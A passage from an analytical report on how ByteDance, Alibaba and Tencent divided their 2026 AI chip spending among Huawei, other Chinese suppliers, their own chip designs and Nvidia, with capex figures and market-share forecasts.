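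Huawei's share of the number of chips would be even higher, because one H200 cost about as much as three 950PRs. But all these totals leave out ByteDance's large rental bills abroad, because renting chips in someone else's data centre generally doesn't count as capital spending.

ByteDance's list of suppliers is more informative. Besides Huawei and Cambricon, it turned in June to the much smaller Iluvatar CoreX. Sources disagreed about how far that deal had got:

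- On 18 June, Howard Liu (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that ByteDance had already bought tens of thousands of Iluvatar processors at a favourable price, citing two sources.
- A week later, Chen (2026), in *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*, described a reported plan to buy at least 50,000 inference chips.
- In July, TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share* (2026), citing Reuters, still described the two companies as being in talks.

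These are probably accounts of the same purchase at different stages. They also fit the later report that Iluvatar had doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 processors, since the June plan was for 50,000.

ByteDance was also evaluating chips from Baidu's Kunlunxin, according to TrendForce, and Liu's sources said it was talking to a few other domestic chipmakers. Analysts told the newspaper that the second tier of Chinese suppliers included Biren, MetaX, Moore Threads and Enflame.

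Using so many makes of chip is expensive because engineers have to adapt their software to each one. ByteDance can spread that cost over a very large amount of traffic, so a separate version of Doubao for 100,000 Iluvatar chips may well be worth the cost. A smaller company would probably do better to use only one or two suppliers.

ByteDance also designs its own chips. Two sources told Reuters in December that it planned to spend more on them in 2027 while continuing to buy from Huawei and Cambricon, AsiaOne reported. The sources didn't say how many chips ByteDance would make or what the chips would be used for.

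ByteDance could have trouble getting its own chips manufactured. After the US tightened its foundry rules in November, TSMC suspended some advanced orders from Chinese chip designers. It generally steered them towards its 28 nm and 40 nm processes, which are several generations behind the 7 nm-class process that SMIC uses for Huawei. If ByteDance has to use SMIC instead, each chip SMIC makes for it could mean one fewer Ascend chip for sale.

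ByteDance would probably divide its work according to where it can use each kind of chip. Regulators had reportedly barred it from using Nvidia chips in new data centres in China, so it would run Doubao and its other apps on Ascend, Cambricon and Iluvatar chips there, and on the Nvidia chips in its older sites. It would train models on the roughly 10,000 H200s it received in the summer and the Nvidia chips it rents in Southeast Asia.

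### Alibaba

Alibaba's capital spending was 67.7 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2026 and 50.5 billion in the September quarter. In those six months it spent about 118 billion yuan ($17.5 billion), nearly as much as the roughly 120 billion yuan it put into AI and cloud infrastructure in the whole year to September 2025. Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Quarterly Profit Halves on Heavy AI Investment, Consumer Subsidies* reported the 120 billion yuan figure.

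Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) attributes the 75% year-on-year rise in capital spending to the timing of purchases, more ordinary processors (CPUs) for AI agents, and higher prices for many chip components. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Alibaba was buying twice as many AI chips. The company gave similar reasons for the 60% rise in the September quarter, and added that it was expanding its computing capacity faster, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). Timing could also explain why spending fell by about 25% from the June quarter to the September quarter.

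Alibaba differs from ByteDance and Tencent mainly through T-Head, its chip subsidiary. Alibaba merged T-Head with its cloud business in the June quarter. By then, more than 650 outside customers in over 20 industries were using T-Head's Zhenwu AI chips through Alibaba Cloud, for training as well as inference.

Huawei is therefore both a supplier to Alibaba and a rival. A carmaker that rents Zhenwu chips from Alibaba Cloud does not need to rent Ascend chips from Huawei's cloud. The two companies' chip businesses also compete for memory, and perhaps for production lines at SMIC.

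Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, explained on the November earnings call how the company would divide the work. According to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026), he said:

- **Training:** Alibaba was already training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips, and expected them to fully support training on the largest scale by the first quarter of 2027. T-Head's best chips would go first to Alibaba's own model development and to a few close partners.
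- **Inference:** Alibaba would buy more chips of different types, including from other Chinese producers.
- **After 2027:** The vast majority of its new AI chips would probably come from T-Head.

He didn't name Huawei, but the 950PR would most obviously be used for inference in this plan. Alibaba's software manages clusters that mix chips from several makers, which makes it easier to add Huawei's chips and to stop buying them later.

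On this timetable, Huawei would fill a gap until T-Head could supply enough chips. T-Head had already shipped 470,000 AI chips by February 2026, well over half the number of 950PRs that Huawei planned to ship that year, though T-Head had taken longer to reach its total. T-Head's next chip, the Zhenwu V900, is due to go on sale in the first quarter of 2027, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). In August, Alibaba Cloud began offering supernodes of the current Zhenwu M890 that can run models of more than 2 trillion parameters, about the size of Alibaba's own Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion.

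Eddie Wu's forecast could easily be too optimistic. T-Head faces the same foundry restrictions as ByteDance's chip designers, and Wu made the forecast a few days after the US announced them, when he had a strong reason to reassure investors. If T-Head fell short, Alibaba would need Huawei for longer. Alibaba also has a financial motive for T-Head to succeed, since Wu expected relying less on other companies' chips to improve profit margins in cloud and AI significantly by 2028.

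The US rules had already made Alibaba reconsider its longer-term plans. *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the company set this target in September. Less than two months later, Eddie Wu said Alibaba might lower the target and reduce its capital spending somewhat, because governments' policies on computing power had changed so much. Alibaba would invest more actively in Chinese computing and its supply chain, according to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* (2026).

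Twenty gigawatts is a huge amount of power for Chinese chips to use. Huawei's cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DTs draws about 100 kilowatts, so:

- 20 gigawatts ÷ 100 kilowatts = 200,000 cabinets
- 200,000 × 64 = 12.8 million chips

Epoch AI expected Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips of all kinds in 2026, and at that rate, making that many chips would take more than eight years. The real number would be lower because cooling and ordinary servers also use power. But a target of this size made sense only if Alibaba could get foreign chips for its sites abroad or if Chinese production grew severalfold.

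Reports of the November call disagree about when spending will peak. According to Yicai Global, Eddie Wu said Alibaba is moving past its period of heaviest investment. 钛媒体 and 饶 both report that the largest phase of sustained investment will be 2027 and the first half of 2028. The second version is more likely to be right, because it appears in two Chinese-language reports and fits Wu's forecast that cash flow would turn positive in the second half of 2028. Alibaba had a cash outflow of 34.5 billion yuan in the September quarter after paying for its investments.

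Alibaba seems to expect a chip shortage in the meantime. Its AI cloud revenue grew 53% in the September quarter, but its growth target for the next financial year is only 30% to 45%. Eddie Wu linked the target to the new export rules and uncertain supplies. He expected growth to return to more than 50% in the second half of 2028, as Alibaba used more domestic computing power.

### Tencent

Tencent's spending rose fastest during 2026:

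| Quarter | Capital spending | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 31.9 billion yuan | +16% |
| April–June | 52.8 billion yuan | +176% |
| July–September | 81.4 billion yuan | +527% |

The last figure differs from the 65.1 billion yuan that Tencent paid in the same quarter because companies often pay for equipment before or after they record the purchase. The 527% increase starts from an unusually low base. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* reports that Tencent spent only 13 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025, which its managers blamed on a change in the supply of AI chips.

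The rise in Tencent's capital spending in 2026 is some of the best public evidence that a large buyer was getting Chinese chips. In May, Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, told investors that capital spending would rise substantially, especially in the second half, as more Chinese-designed ASICs, which are chips designed for a narrow range of tasks, became available (KrASIA, *Tencent’s AI push gets harder to price after muted first quarter*). Spending then rose by more than half from the second quarter to the third.

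Mitchell named no supplier, so it is unclear how much of this went to Huawei. Tencent had also struck a reported $3 billion deal for memory from CXMT, according to The Next Web's *Tencent’s AI compute bill outgrew its cash flow*. That is about 20 billion yuan, or a quarter of the third-quarter total, though the payments may have been spread over a longer period. High equipment prices also raised the bill.

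Changes in Tencent's cloud business also suggest that supply had improved. In May, Mitchell said Tencent Cloud had long been short of GPUs and had held back from renting them out to keep enough for Tencent's own products, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s First-Quarter Profit Jumps 21% as Capex Tops USD4.4 Billion*. By the third quarter, Tencent was giving more computing power to outside customers.

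Tencent's own computing needs had also grown. WorkBuddy, its AI office assistant, had more than 10 million daily users and consumed over 100 trillion tokens a day by November, according to Tencent's third-quarter filing. ByteDance's Doubao models had processed 180 trillion tokens a day in June. Much of WorkBuddy's total may be stored text that needs little new computing, but Tencent could clearly use a large number of inference chips.

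Huawei was Tencent's largest Chinese chip supplier in 2026, and one of Reuters' sources expected it to remain so in 2027. Two people said Tencent might also direct more money to Enflame, a chipmaker it partly owns. Tencent benefits as a shareholder if Enflame's sales and value rise, a benefit it doesn't get when it buys from Huawei. But Enflame also has to find manufacturing capacity, and it is far from clear that it could replace much of Huawei's supply.

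Tencent invested in DeepSeek's first funding round and built DeepSeek's V4 model into its own products, according to The Next Web. This gives Tencent an easy way to use Huawei's chips.

In November, Tencent's managers distinguished sharply between inference and training. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, considered Chinese suppliers fully capable of supporting inference. Mitchell said that domestic chips were producing far more tokens than Tencent had expected a year earlier. He credited efficient models such as Tencent's Hy4 flash, so the chips may account for only part of the improvement.

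Lau was much less optimistic about training. He said the new restrictions had reduced the advanced computing that Chinese companies could rent or build abroad, and that Tencent's next model might take longer as a result. This is more credible than the praise for inference, because a company has little to gain from telling investors that its next model could be late. Moonshot, a Chinese AI startup, also warned that losing access to computing abroad could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year.

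Tencent therefore probably uses Huawei's chips for its apps and for cloud customers who want to run models. It can train on the Nvidia chips it stockpiled earlier, on about 10,000 newly delivered H200s, and on any Nvidia chips it can still use abroad. In late 2025 it had A100s and H100s in its overseas cloud and gaming operations.

Accounts of Tencent's 2027 spending differ. One of Reuters' sources expected it to fall from the 2026 level, while Mitchell said that cash payments would fluctuate around their peak through 2027 and probably decline after that. Both could be right if the fall is small, or if the source was counting orders and Mitchell was counting payments. Mitchell spoke on the record, but Tencent may have revised its plans in the two weeks between his remarks and the Reuters report. Unlike Alibaba, Tencent has set no multi-year target, so it can cut spending without breaking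 a promise.

Tencent can also tolerate the risk of buying too many chips. Mitchell told analysts in August that the company could earn a decent return immediately by renting out all its computing power, and Lau said that in the worst case it could recover its costs that way. Renting out chips works only while computing power is scarce, and a 950PR may be harder to rent out than an Nvidia chip because customers would have to adapt their software.

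### The three firms compared

The capital spending figures in the table cover different periods. None of the firms has published a full account of how it divides work among its chips, so the rows on chip use are partly inferred from what each chip does well and where each firm can use it.

| | ByteDance | Alibaba | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending in 2026 | Up to $70 billion under discussion in May | 118 billion yuan ($17.5 billion), April to September | 166 billion yuan (about $25 billion), January to September |
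| Own chips | Designs its own and plans to spend more on them | T-Head, which also serves outside customers | Part-owner of Enflame |
| Other Chinese suppliers | Huawei, Cambricon, Iluvatar | Huawei and others | Huawei (the largest), Kunlunxin |
| Likely use of Huawei chips | Inference for Doubao and other apps | Inference, alongside T-Head's chips | Inference for its apps and cloud customers |
| Nvidia chips in China | Older stock and about 10,000 H200s | Older stock, with no confirmed H200 deliveries | Older stock and about 10,000 H200s |
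| Nvidia chips abroad | Rented, mainly for training | Rented for training, with more hardware planned | Used for cloud, games and probably training |
| Direction for 2027 | More of its own chips, with continued purchases from Huawei and Cambricon | More T-Head chips | Huawei still the largest Chinese supplier, perhaps more from Enflame |

Huawei's position looks safest at Tencent and weakest at Alibaba. Judging by its budget, ByteDance is probably Huawei's biggest customer of the three, but it also has the most other Chinese suppliers. T-Head, Enflame and ByteDance's own designs could also take a good deal of the spending that the three firms were moving from Nvidia to Chinese chips.

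Three of Reuters' sources expected AI investment by Chinese cloud companies as a whole to slow in 2027.

### The wider market

The same shift appears in estimates for the whole Chinese market. In June 2026, TrendForce forecast how the country's AI server market would divide among three groups of chip suppliers (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*).

| Source of the chips | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
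|---|---|---|
| Foreign suppliers, including Nvidia and AMD | 34% | 21% |
| Chinese chip suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon | 46% | 56% |
| Chips designed by Chinese internet companies | 20% | 23% |

In this forecast, foreign suppliers' share falls by 13 percentage points, while the share of companies like Huawei rises by 10 and that of the internet companies' own chips by only 3. So in-house chips were not yet replacing Huawei's in 2026, whatever Alibaba planned for later.

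The investment bank Bernstein expected a much steeper fall for Nvidia, from about 40% of China's AI chip market in 2025 to around 8% in 2026, with Huawei taking more than half. TrendForce's news service relayed those figures from another outlet. The two forecasts can't be measuring the same thing, because Bernstein gives Nvidia alone a larger share for 2025 than TrendForce gives all foreign suppliers together. One may count servers and the other the value of chips. Both show foreign suppliers losing share and Chinese suppliers holding most of the market in 2026.

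Both forecasts cover the market in China and probably leave out chips rented abroad. A company could buy only Ascend chips in China and still train all its models on Nvidia chips in other countries.

In a survey published in July, Bloomberg Intelligence asked 60 Chinese executives about their budgets for AI accelerators. They expected to spend 46% of those budgets on domestic products over the next 12 months, up from 30% at the time of the survey (Gao, 2026, *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia's advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers*). Many were also evaluating accelerators from Cambricon and Hygon, another Chinese chipmaker.

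The survey is poor evidence about ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent because the executives worked at software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies. The sample is also small, at 60, and one large internet company can spend more on chips than many banks and retailers combined. The survey report describes Alibaba and Tencent as companies that would profit from the shift by supplying AI infrastructure to others. If the respondents follow through, more of the two firms' cloud customers will be willing to rent Chinese chips, which would make Ascend chips more useful to Tencent and T-Head's chips more useful to Alibaba.
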